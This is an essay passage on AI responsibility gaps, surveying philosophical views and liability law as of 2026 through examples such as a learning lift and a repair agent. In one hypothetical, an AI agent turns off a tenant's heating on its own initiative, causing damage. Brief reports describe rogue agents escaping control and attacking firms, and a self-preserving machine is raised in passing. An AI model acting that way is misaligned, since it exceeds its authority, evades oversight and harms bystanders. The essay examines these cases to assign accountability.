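Simpson and Müller call the level of reliability a machine must have its tolerance level. It depends on what the machine is worth, what greater reliability would cost and who would suffer if it failed. If a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. If it collapses because a driver took a seven-ton lorry across when the marked limit was five, the driver is responsible. But if it collapses after rain of a kind that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because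 building a bridge strong enough to survive it would have wasted resources that people needed elsewhere.

With some products, a single failure does not show whether the product is good enough. Simpson and Müller give the example of a man who hallucinates after taking the malaria drug mefloquine. If the acceptable rate of hallucinations is one patient in 1,000, only figures for all patients can show whether the drug meets that standard. A company whose drug meets it is not to blame for the man's hallucinations, though it may owe him compensation.

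They accept that engineered systems can leave a gap in blame, and they give automated lifts as an example of a machine simple enough to do so. They think this gap is permissible, but they deny Sparrow's gap, which concerns machines that partly choose their own ends. They think giving a weapon to a machine that is nearly competent to use it is negligent in the same way as handing a learner the car keys and letting them drive alone.

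For Simpson and Müller, a single half-hour wait, like a single patient's hallucinations, would not be enough to assign blame. They would want to know how the lifts performed over thousands of journeys, so Matthias's figure of 97% of lifts running close to their best is more useful than he allowed. If the lifts were reliable enough, the executive might get compensation, but nobody would be to blame. If they weren't, the fault would lie with the engineers for building them badly, the building's staff for running them outside their limits, or a public authority for failing to set a proper standard.

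A low number of deaths does not by itself make a risk acceptable. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves 11, but only by making the risk five times as great for a million people, who could fairly ask why they should bear it. Simpson and Müller add a third policy that removes the risk for half the population and halves it for everyone else, leaving 10 expected deaths. They find this acceptable, though unequal, unless some policy could achieve the same total while sharing the risk equally.

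Simpson and Müller argue that robot weapons could resemble this last policy, because an army that sends robots removes the risk to its own soldiers. But enemy civilians must be safer than they would be facing human troops, and the risk to them must be as low as technology allows. They admit that experts disagree about whether robots would make civilians safer. Their argument therefore shows that a gap in blame can be acceptable, but not that any given machine meets these conditions.

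The philosopher Peter Königs made a more general argument in a 2022 paper, granting that gaps may arise but holding that they need not worry us much. He argues that a machine's autonomy does not excuse a negligent manufacturer, so gaps can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, and manufacturers still have a reason to take care. *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (Champagne, 2025) discusses and rejects his view. Huzeyfe Demirtas argued similarly to Königs in a 2023 dissertation. Demirtas holds that a soldier who takes every reasonable precaution before shooting an arrow into a war zone is not responsible if it kills someone, and that the same is true of a soldier who deploys AI with equal care. Even if this leaves a gap, Demirtas argues, it is no reason against developing or using AI. On both views, if the people behind the lift were careful, the executive was simply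 unlucky.

Champagne replies that a gap no one needs to worry about is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers no one, because saying that responsibility is missing already means saying that something is wrong. Königs anticipated this reply. If the word "gap" implies a problem, he would say that these cases are not gaps, and Champagne would welcome that as progress. So this part of the dispute is largely about a word, and the executive has the same grounds for complaint whichever of them is right.

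Champagne's other, more substantial objection is that an autonomous machine may do something terrible while working exactly as its designers built it, whereas an arrow that kills the wrong person has gone astray. Champagne compares the machine to a cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that pick their own direction. Telling engineers to foresee and limit the harm is useless, because nobody can do that for an agent that makes its own decisions. Champagne also cites a 2022 finding that larger neural networks can be more likely to depart from what people want, which suggests that progress in AI will not remove the difficulty.

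But Champagne insists that only autonomy resembling free will creates a gap, and then gives as a real example the lift, which has nothing like free will. The lift adjusts its settings to shorten waiting times, and Champagne agrees that it will tend to succeed. A manufacturer can measure this tendency and add a rule that no call may go unanswered for more than ten minutes. Königs is right about machines like the lift. Champagne's objection applies to machines with the strong autonomy of Sparrow's bomber.

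Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further than Königs by arguing that some gaps are good. Some decisions are tragic because every option wrongs or fails someone. People can deny this, hand the decision to someone else, or make it and live with the burden. Delegating it to a machine could spare a person that burden, but only if people accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result. This benefits a doctor who must choose which patient gets the last bed more than it benefits the patient who is refused, who loses the chance to ask a person why.

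### Owing an answer without being at fault

Kiener believes that far too many people are responsible for the harm AI causes, not too few. By "responsible" he means answerable. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability.

His model is a lorry driver, first described by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver dismissed the accident as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would show contempt for the child's parents. They have a right to ask what happened, and he has to tell them, assure them that he took care and perhaps apologise, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

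Kiener bases this duty on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today but didn't has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologize. Likewise, the driver had reason to keep pedestrians safe. He can no longer do that for this child, and answering to the family is part of the next best thing he can do.

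Other philosophers disagree about the driver. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and this accident doesn't reflect the driver's. One could also say that decency requires the driver to talk to the parents, and that this doesn't make the driver responsible for the death. Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive and offers it as the best explanation of what people expect from someone in the driver's position.

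To apply the idea to AI, Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose engineer, Carol, designed it to speed up on a clear road. The car's sensors sometimes mistake a brief gap in fog for clear conditions. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. The crash would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, though one of them may have a stronger duty to answer than the other. Kiener excludes anyone whose part of the system never came into play, such as the designer of a faulty backup that would have caused the crash if something else had not caused it first. Testers, regulators, interface designers, safety consultants and executives could still be answerable.

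This abundance creates a dilemma. Nobody has the means to hold all these people to account, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. Kiener suggests that someone could solve the second problem by voluntarily accepting responsibility. His account also offers a simpler solution. As he says, if some contributors have a stronger duty to answer, it isn't arbitrary to ask them first.

A more serious worry is that answers cannot replace blame. Kiener responds that a gap exists only if responsibility is absent and people need it. He sees no further need for blame once people have properly answered to one another, unless their answers show that someone was at fault. This is plausible for the lorry driver but harder to accept for Sparrow's bombed soldiers, whose relatives might hear a sincere explanation from everyone involved and still think that a massacre requires more. Kiener's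 theory also gives no reason to expect armies to restrain themselves if explanations were all they ever owed.

The executive on the 34th floor would have many people to question about her wait. The engineers who designed the lift's learning system, the testers, the installers and the building's manager all contributed to it, and all plausibly had some duty to prevent such waits, though they may all be blameless.

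### The reduction to many hands

Kiener's list of contributors looks much like the problem of many hands. *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the responsibility gap is either that problem or the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups. Which one it is depends on what kind of agent an AI system is. According to Llorca Albareda's 2024 conference abstract, if the system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should understand it as a responsible collective, as some philosophers understand companies. If it cannot bear responsibility, even if it is a moral agent in some weaker sense, the problem is one of many hands. AI still adds to that problem, because people now have to answer for enormous databases and for the criteria used in training, and because AI systems are more numerous and widespread than earlier technologies.

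A lift is hardly a moral agent, so on this view the executive's complaint belongs with the ferry disaster and other failures to which many people contributed, and the lift's ability to learn is incidental.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, also denies that AI must create a gap, but it contains a good argument against this reduction. It compares the search for a culprit to stepping in chewing gum. Somebody is to blame for dropping the gum, though the person who stepped in it will never find out who. The chapter treats the ferry similarly. A crew member slept while the doors stood open, someone else failed to check them, and the designers had put no warning lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were responsible, and the puzzle is how responsible each of them was. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, nobody is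 responsible.

This contrast is slightly overstated. On van de Poel's stricter definition of many hands, every individual has an adequate excuse, so someone searching for a culprit would find nobody there either. A better way to separate the problems is to consider a case with only one person, such as an engineer who designs, trains, owns and runs the lift in her own building. There is no problem of many hands, but she still could not have predicted the half-hour wait. If Matthias is right about how much control responsibility requires, the gap remains, and Llorca Albareda's reduction is incomplete.

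### Practices that adapt

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) trace the debate to a different old dispute and take no position on whether gaps exist. Some philosophers think that capacities such as control determine who is responsible, and that blame is appropriate only when it fits those facts. Others, following a common reading of Strawson, think that our practices of holding people responsible determine who is responsible. Sparrow and Himmelreich both begin with capacities, so they can argue about control. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who began with practices and still believed in a gap. This is unsurprising, because if practices determine responsibility, people can adjust them when a new kind of machine appears.

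Their main example of someone who begins with practices is Daniel Tigard, who in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) opposes both the pessimists who want to halt or scale back AI and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, because both assume it exists. He argues that responsibility takes several forms. People ask for reasons as well as expressing resentment, and they already adapt these responses to a huge range of individuals. If one response doesn't suit a harm caused by AI, another may.

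In the tower, the executive complains, the manager explains and apologises, and the manufacturer changes the settings. Over time, people might accept "the lift was still learning" as a reason for being late, just as they accept heavy traffic. Someone who shares Tigard's view could say that nothing is missing from this exchange.

However, practices can also change for the worse. Oimann and Tollon point out that if most people started to blame very young children, the children would not become responsible. Defenders of practice-based views usually answer that a response must also be fitting. Fear of a stick that looks like a snake is understandable, but it does not fit the stick. They then have to explain what makes blame fitting. An obvious part of the answer is whether the person had control, which brings back the control condition that Matthias started from.

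In experiments by Kneer and Christen, participants assigned considerable responsibility to an AI pilot. Philosophers who base responsibility on capacities can call this a mistake, though they should explain why people make it. If practices determine who is responsible, this is less clearly a mistake, and Oimann and Tollon think Tigard and others like him should take the idea of blaming robots seriously. Few people who deny the gap would want to do so by accepting that robots can be blamed.

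### Two concepts in place of one

Many writers use the term "responsibility gap" for different problems, so a natural suggestion is to replace it. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the concept is defective and divides it into two: an epistemic responsibility gap, which is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a control misalignment, which is a mismatch in who has control.

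The lift could involve an epistemic gap or a control misalignment. If one of the engineers skipped a test and the records do not show which one, that is an epistemic gap, and better records would close it. If the building's manager has to deal with angry tenants but only the manufacturer can change the settings, that looks like a control misalignment, and the remedy is to give the manager a way to override the system. Veluwenkamp's proposal has the advantage of identifying a specific remedy for each problem.

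The proposal follows earlier work with Frank Hindriks, *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), in which Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argued that there are no responsibility gaps, because the harms are either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They said the real problem is a "control gap", in which a machine controls its own behaviour too poorly to keep the risk at a morally acceptable level. A lift that regularly failed to come when called would have one.

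Neither new concept covers the case that interested Matthias most. Suppose the records are complete, everyone had the control they should have had, and investigators still find nobody at fault. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call the harm blameless. That is reasonable when a lift arrives late, but for graver harms they need a further argument that the victims should regard what happened as they would a storm.

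### Which step each critic disputes

The table sets out where these critics depart from the argument of 2004 and which kind of responsibility their own view does not supply.

| Critic | Step in dispute | Responsibility still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Himmelreich | That makers and operators lack enough control. Choosing to run the risk is control enough. | Culpability, when the risk was reasonable |
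| Simpson and Müller, Königs, Demirtas | That a harm with nobody to blame is a problem. The premises may hold for some accidents. | Culpability for those accidents, and any assurance that victims will get an explanation |
| Kiener | That responsibility requires control. Answerability does not. | Culpability, unless an inquiry finds fault |
| Llorca Albareda | That learning is what takes control away. The difficulty lies in the number of contributors, or in the nature of group agents. | Culpability, when every contributor has an excuse |
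| Tigard | That control settles who is responsible, whatever people's practices are. | Culpability, when blame would be unfair |
| Veluwenkamp | That the remaining harms form a single kind of gap. | Answerability for harms that were nobody's fault |

None of them disputes the premise that people will keep using learning machines. Champagne, who defends the gap, comes closest by pointing out that people lived without autonomous robots for almost all of history and could choose not to release them.

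Most of the critics are content to leave culpability unaccounted for. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, instead argues that AI creates no culpability gap but does create gaps in accountability and in active responsibility. The critics depend on active responsibility more than they acknowledge. Himmelreich's argument about the commander requires someone to have tested the weapon, Simpson and Müller's requires an authority to set the standard, and Kiener's contributors are answerable only because they already had duties to guard against the harm. If nobody has decided how long a lift may leave a call unanswered, it is hard to tell whether the executive's half-hour wait was an acceptable accident.

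## Filling the gap by accepting responsibility or by liability law

A society could ensure that someone is responsible for what learning machines do without giving the machines a moral sense or limiting their autonomy. A person could accept responsibility for a machine before it starts work, or a legislature could decide who pays when it causes harm. Neither approach requires proof that the makers or operators had control of the machine.

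### The blank check

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose a way to fill the gap, though Champagne was still defending its existence in 2025. They accept Sparrow's claim that neither the programmers nor the robot can fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon bombs surrendering soldiers. But they argue that he overlooked another candidate, such as a general or a president, who could agree in advance to take the blame and the punishment for whatever the weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility because everyone knows who has accepted it but not how much blame and punishment that person will face.

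Champagne and Tonkens argue that a signature could make someone responsible because people connect things by agreement all the time, as when they connect the word "chair" with chairs. They admit that scapegoating works in the same way, but a scapegoat has not consented. Their model is a ship's captain, who takes the blame for her officers' conduct even when nobody can trace it to anything she did, because she accepted this when she took the post. The general would likewise accept the risk in return for the prestige of high office, and would also get the credit for anything good the robots did.

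The two philosophers do not endorse such weapons. They expect an officer who faces punishment to insist on thorough testing, and they hold that the army should not deploy the weapons if nobody will sign. They even suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, since the answers might be enough to halt development.

Kiener, who now thinks that AI brings an abundance of responsibility, has also considered whether people could close responsibility gaps at will if they do exist. He rejects the blank check because blame implies fault. If the general deployed the weapons carelessly, she deserves blame whether or not she signed. But if she took every proper care, offering to accept blame does not make her deserve it, just as people do not come to deserve hatred by saying that they do.

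Champagne and Tonkens could propose punishing the general without blaming her, since criminal law sometimes convicts people who were not at fault. Kiener replies that such offences are mostly minor and carry little stigma, whereas the general would be punished for a massacre. Such offences also tend to burden whoever profits from a dangerous activity, and the general acts more for her country than for herself. He adds that the punishment would be fairer if she could choose case by case whether to accept it, but that she might then decline and leave the gap open. This last objection is weak, and much easier to answer than the one about fault, because under the original proposal a weapon is not used unless someone accepts responsibility for it.

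The comparison with the captain does not answer it. A captain can train, watch and discipline her officers, so when they behave badly, people reasonably suspect that she neglected one of these duties. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders are guilty of their troops' crimes only if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. Their guilt depends on fault, not on a signature.

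Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, call the blank check a form of scapegoating and say it cannot work for self-driving cars, because their owners hold no high office. They propose instead that a machine has no right of its own to act freely, because it cannot respect the same right in others. The user lends the machine their own right, and so is responsible for what it does. This explains why a user can't disown what the car does, but Kiener's objection applies here too, since a user who chose a safe car and maintained it properly did nothing wrong in lending it that right.

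Still, a signature can change what counts as fault. A general who has publicly vouched for a weapon has a duty to find out how it behaves, and she is to blame if she signs without reading the test reports. The blank check is therefore a good way to create active responsibility, but it does not make a careful general culpable when the weapon does something nobody expected.

### Volunteering to answer

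Kiener thinks someone can become answerable, though not culpable, by declaring "I take responsibility for this." He compares the declaration to a promise. According to the philosopher David Owens, people can bind themselves by promises because it is valuable to have some control over what others owe us. Kiener argues that the victims of a machine have a similar interest. They want somebody to owe them an explanation, not just to offer one, and they want to decide for themselves whether to let that person off. If nobody owes them an explanation yet, the declaration creates the obligation. Unlike the blank check, it can come after the harm.

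Only people who helped to develop or use the system can fill the gap by accepting responsibility. If a stranger claimed responsibility for a surgical robot's mistake, the patient would be baffled or insulted, and the claim might draw attention away from people who ought to speak up. Accepting responsibility is worth most when the person was close to the harm or played an important part in it.

Kiener argues that the declaration is needed because a victim's need for an answer does not by itself oblige anybody to give one. Wanting to be owed something does not create an obligation. For example, he has no obligation to paint his neighbour's house, however much the neighbour would like him to have one. He adds that a genuine apology admits responsibility, so without the declaration a blameless engineer could only express regret.

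This proposal is more modest than the blank check, and more convincing. Its main weakness is that people may stay silent, and Kiener concedes that nothing guarantees they won't. He answers in part that taking responsibility may be a moral duty when the harm is severe and nobody else is in a position to do it, and that employers and armies could make it a condition of certain posts. Such a condition is fairer than the blank check because giving an explanation is a much lighter burden than a prison sentence.

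### When nobody volunteers

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that engineers are obliged to accept responsibility whether or not they volunteer to. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. Although the parents did not pour it, they should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would have failed to understand something about being parents.

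Goetze calls this relation moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where one agent's actions end and another's begin. Engineers are entangled with the systems they build because they choose the training data, decide what the training rewards and judge when it is complete. If such a system kills a child in a war, the engineers owe the family an apology and an account of what happened, and should change the system or perhaps give up their military contracts. These duties do not imply that the engineers are to blame.

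The gravy example is persuasive, but Goetze's measure of how much people owe is less so. It makes a person's obligation stronger the more central the role that connects them to the harm is to their identity. An engineer who lives for her work would then owe the family more than a colleague who works only for the salary, even if they wrote the same code. Soldiers and politicians are entangled as well, so the family still has to work out whom to ask first.

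*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes dividing the duties surrounding a medical AI system in advance. Doctors and hospitals should take on the duties of explaining the system's results to patients and answering for harm it has already done, while the programmers and their companies should take on those of anticipating errors and preventing them from happening again. In the paper's example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his, whose workings nobody can inspect, finds it benign. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Under the proposal, the radiologist would apologise for having given the patient a false sense of security, the hospital might help with the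 family's costs, and the company would use the error to improve the system.

Lang and colleagues accept that none of these people deserves blame. To explain why refusing responsibility would still be wrong, they borrow the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation". Normally, someone who declines to do more than duty requires does nothing wrong. In a forced case, a person must either do something especially praiseworthy or do something wrong for which nobody could blame them. Lang and colleagues think the hospital is in this position because it chose to rely on a system it knew was opaque.

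Their argument is inconsistent about whether that choice was a fault. They write that doctors will be culpably ignorant of something whether they use the system or not, yet they also insist that the doctors are blameless. If the ignorance is culpable, somebody is at fault and the gap is smaller. If it is not, it gives little reason to call a refusal wrong. Their account also offers little to a family whose hospital refuses, since the family has then suffered a second wrong for which nobody is to blame.

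In *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, Gong (2025) proposes assigning responsibility, even to people who don't accept it, based mainly on whether they voluntarily did something that made the situation uncontrolled and expected to benefit from it. Gong argues that every apparent gap involves at least one such person. This fits a company that replaces its staff with an AI agent better than it fits a general, who may gain little personally. But expecting to profit is a better reason to make someone pay than to blame them, and the law can make people pay without their consent.

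### Four routes to compensation

Suppose a housing company uses an AI agent to arrange repairs. A software company built the agent on another developer's language model and gave it access to the heating controls to test boilers. One weekend in January, a tenant doesn't answer the agent's messages. The agent concludes the flat is empty and turns off the heating to save money, though nobody asked it to. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins the furniture of the woman downstairs.

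She could base a claim on any of four legal doctrines. The details differ between countries, but the outlines are these:

| Doctrine | What the injured person must show | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm | A landlord ignores a leaking pipe |
| Product liability | A product was defective and the defect caused the harm | A kettle with a faulty switch starts a fire |
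| Strict liability | An unusually dangerous activity or animal caused the harm | A neighbour's pet tiger bites someone |
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a wrong in the course of the job | A delivery driver hits a parked car |

Under negligence law, the woman has a fair case against the housing company if it never asked what the agent could control, and against the software company if it left the heating controls open when no boiler needed testing. Her case against the model's developer is weaker, because it had never heard of the building and would say it could not have foreseen the harm. She also has to prove what went wrong inside systems she cannot inspect, and she gets no compensation if everyone took reasonable care.

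Under **product liability**, the woman can criticise the agent instead of the people behind it. She has to show that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and it seems reasonable to expect that a repair service will not cut off the heating during a frost. The maker generally cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful. However, a single bad result does not always prove a defect, as with the malaria drug that Simpson and Müller discuss. Product liability also applies mainly to manufacturers and sellers, so the housing company, which only used the agent, would usually not be liable under it.

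**Strict liability.** In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, a law professor, explains that people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for injuries they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil argues for treating the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way. That would make the developer liable, which negligence law tends not to do. But a court is unlikely to see a service that books plumbers as abnormally dangerous. Goetze discusses a more suitable proposal by Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini, who suggest strict liability for learning machines. The law already applies strict liability to livestock, which are not especially dangerous but wander without instructions, and owners must pay when their animals damage a neighbour's property.

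**Vicarious liability.** If a human caretaker had carelessly turned off the heating to save the company money, the company would have to pay, because an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit while doing its work. But LawAI, a legal research institute, points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law imposes duties on persons and AI agents are not persons, so it is currently unclear how an agent could break the law at all. Without a wrong by the agent, the company is not vicariously liable. A legislature could solve this by making the company pay whenever the same act would have been negligent if a human had done it. The woman would then have a claim even if everyone had been careful in choosing and testing the agent.

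### The law in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest with product liability. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old law covers only products marketed before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product launched on the 9th. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this by changing the date to 8 December.

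Under the new directive, the woman downstairs could sue the software company as manufacturer, and possibly the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. The court can order them to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once she has shown that it is likely. It must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. In judging safety, the court considers a product's ability to keep learning after release.

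The directive covers injury, private property and private data, but not purely financial losses, so the executive stranded by the lift on the 34th floor could not use it to recover her money. Manufacturers can also defend themselves by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. This defence resembles Matthias's argument that nobody could have known what the machine had learned to do. So even a law that does not require fault can leave a victim without compensation if the danger was undiscoverable.

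A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive proposed by the European Commission in 2022, would have helped people sue companies that merely use AI, such as the housing company. It would have let courts in negligence cases presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against the housing company therefore depend on each country's own rules about fault.

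California instead removed one defence. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and is "narrow but targeted". It does not make anyone strictly liable. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains, the state's general rule is still that people answer for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The housing company could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that no careful company would have expected a repair agent to turn off the heating. If the court agreed, the woman could lose her negligence claim for much the same reason as before.

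The United Kingdom has decided in advance who is responsible for one kind of machine, the self-driving car. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself on British roads only if a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding. The regulator can fine the company, and it is a crime for the company to falsify or withhold safety information. Under a 2018 act, the car's insurer pays the victims and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault. In June 2025 the government said it planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

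The authorised company has signed something like a blank check, but Kiener's objection doesn't apply because the company has accepted duties and costs instead of blame. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's worry about ordinary car owners doesn't apply either. However, the scheme depends on a regulator approving each type of car before it is used, for a task that everyone understands. It would be much harder for a regulator to approve an AI agent that can take on almost any job.

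### Agents that outrun the law

Legal commentators in 2026 mostly agree that the rules for AI agents are incomplete. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. This matches the burst pipes case, where the developer was the hardest party to reach. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that the law has no clear answer when an agent escapes its developer's control and attacks another firm, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic had done. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

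*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how Joshua Joseph, Jordi Weinstock and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center sort the cases using medieval English law on animals. They ask how dangerous a system is and whether it has an owner who can be held responsible. The repair agent is like a Pomeranian, since it is fairly harmless and its owner pays for the damage. A system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. A freely copied model that thousands of people have modified is like a fox, which people tolerate although nobody controls it. A network of agents that earns money, writes software and creates further agents without human oversight is like a wolf.

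No doctrine in the table covers wolves, because each requires a defendant. A legislature could name one in advance, such as whoever released the first agent, but that person may be untraceable or have no money. Even a company that is easy to find can't pay for a large enough harm. Courts can't collect more than the company and its insurers have, so once the possible damages exceed that amount, the risk of a larger disaster gives the company no more reason to be careful. Weil proposes in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that people be allowed to sue AI companies over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic", while the company and the courts still exist.

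Others doubt that more liability is wise. Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) reports the legal scholar Kevin Frazier's argument that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares liability with two alternatives. One offers companies immunity if they accept outside audits and disclose how they work. The other is a fund that compensates victims quickly without requiring proof of fault. A fund could pay the victims of an ownerless agent, which is not possible under any of the four doctrines. But it would weaken companies' incentive to find and fix dangers before release, which Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes, unless those with worse records had to pay more into it.

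### What a payment settles

An insurer's payment for the furniture settles who bears the loss, but not whether anybody wronged the woman downstairs. The same is true of paying the medical bills of the child whom the robot dog injured. Goetze says that strict liability "solves the wrong problem" if the problem is blame. Under such a rule, a company pays whether it was reckless or did everything right.

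A negligence judgment comes closer to blame, because the court finds that somebody took too little care. But the court judges that care by what a reasonable person would have done, and an honest but overworked employee can fall short of this standard without deserving much resentment. Many claims also end in a private settlement in which the company admits nothing. The woman may then get her money and never learn why the agent turned off the heating, so paying her can leave both the company's answerability and any question of culpability unresolved.

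Compensation and explanations can come from different sources. The Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who investigate accidents involving self-driving cars to reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability. The family of someone killed by such a car could receive compensation from an insurer and an account of the crash from the inspectors. If the company had taken proper care, nobody would be culpable, even if the insurer paid.

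## The first remedy: machines that recognise and decline harmful orders

Compensation and inspections help only after someone has been hurt. A machine that recognised a harmful order and refused it could prevent the harm. Refusal here means openly declining an order rather than failing at it or secretly doing something else.

Suppose the shop manager who told an AI agent to cut the cost of refunds now explicitly orders it to reject every claim over £50, even valid ones. Neither the developer nor the company that deployed the agent reads the orders it receives, and customers will find out only when their refunds don't arrive. If the agent obeys, nobody else can stop the harm in time.

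### The case for moral checks

As machines do more on their own, people have fewer chances to step in. Machines that plan also have to predict the effects of their actions, so a machine may have information that an order will hurt someone when no human does. Supporters of moral checks argue that it is wrong to build such a machine to ignore this information. The clearest example is a driverless car about to crash. Formosa and Ryan point out in *Making Moral Machines* that there is no time to bring a human into the decision, so the car has to settle whose safety comes first.

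The argument applies only to machines with a good deal of what Hellström calls autonomous power, the degree to which they can act and decide by themselves. A landmine has too little autonomous power to assess anything before it explodes. The Phalanx, a gun that navies use against incoming missiles, has much more, because in automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at targets without a human operator.

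Hellström argues that, judged by the likely consequences, developing robots that make life-and-death decisions without some kind of moral framework would be "highly immoral". He admits that the first frameworks will be primitive, but thinks that without them purely technical considerations would govern the robots, leaving people little scope to set standards for them or criticise what they do. He treats moral quality as one more measure of performance. Just as a robot vacuum cleaner should remove dust without ruining the furniture, a battlefield robot should do its job in an ethically acceptable way.

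If this argument is right, it is wrong to build lethal robots without moral checks, but it does not follow that building them with checks is acceptable. Sparrow could agree with all of it and still want armies not to use such weapons. There are also other ways to prevent harm. The Phalanx, for example, fires by itself only inside a "kill box", an area that civilians may not enter. Hellström expects such boxes to be of limited value once robots move around freely and meet situations nobody has seen before.

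The philosopher Alejandro Rosas develops the point about foresight in his contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). He imagines a machine that can learn any kind of fact, including what harms people. If it learned nothing about why those harms matter, it might protect itself no matter how much it harmed others. Rosas did not think the robots of 2019 were like this, and he believed that built-in rules were enough for them. The argument is stronger for today's AI agents, which use language models with very broad knowledge.

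### Whose duty it is

Most of these writers place the duty on people. Hellström addresses robot developers. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose 2009 book *Moral Machines* helped to establish the field, also write about what designers should supply. In a 2006 article quoted in van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), they and Iva Smit say that increasingly autonomous systems will need "ethical subroutines" of their own. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, a philosopher and a computer scientist who build such systems, are the most explicit. In their part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, they say that machines lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible. They welcome this because they want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on the people who designed and built it.

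*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) is the exception because it holds that an autonomous machine would itself have obligations. Hooker calls behaviour autonomous if people can reasonably explain it both by the mechanism that produced it and by the agent's reasons for it. He does not use the term to mean a wide range of actions. A mosquito's bite can be explained only by its mechanism, but when Hooker's imagined household robot leaves the dishes unwashed because its mechanic has warned it about rust, its behaviour can also be explained by its reasons.

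Hooker then argues that a reason that justifies an act for one agent must justify it for every agent in the same position. Someone who lies merely because it is convenient is therefore committed to everyone lying whenever it is convenient. But if everyone did that, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer work. Because the liar's reasons undermine themselves, he concludes that they cannot explain the lie as an action at all. On this view, unethical behaviour is never truly autonomous, so a truly autonomous machine must be ethical and would decline an order to lie to customers for the shop's convenience.

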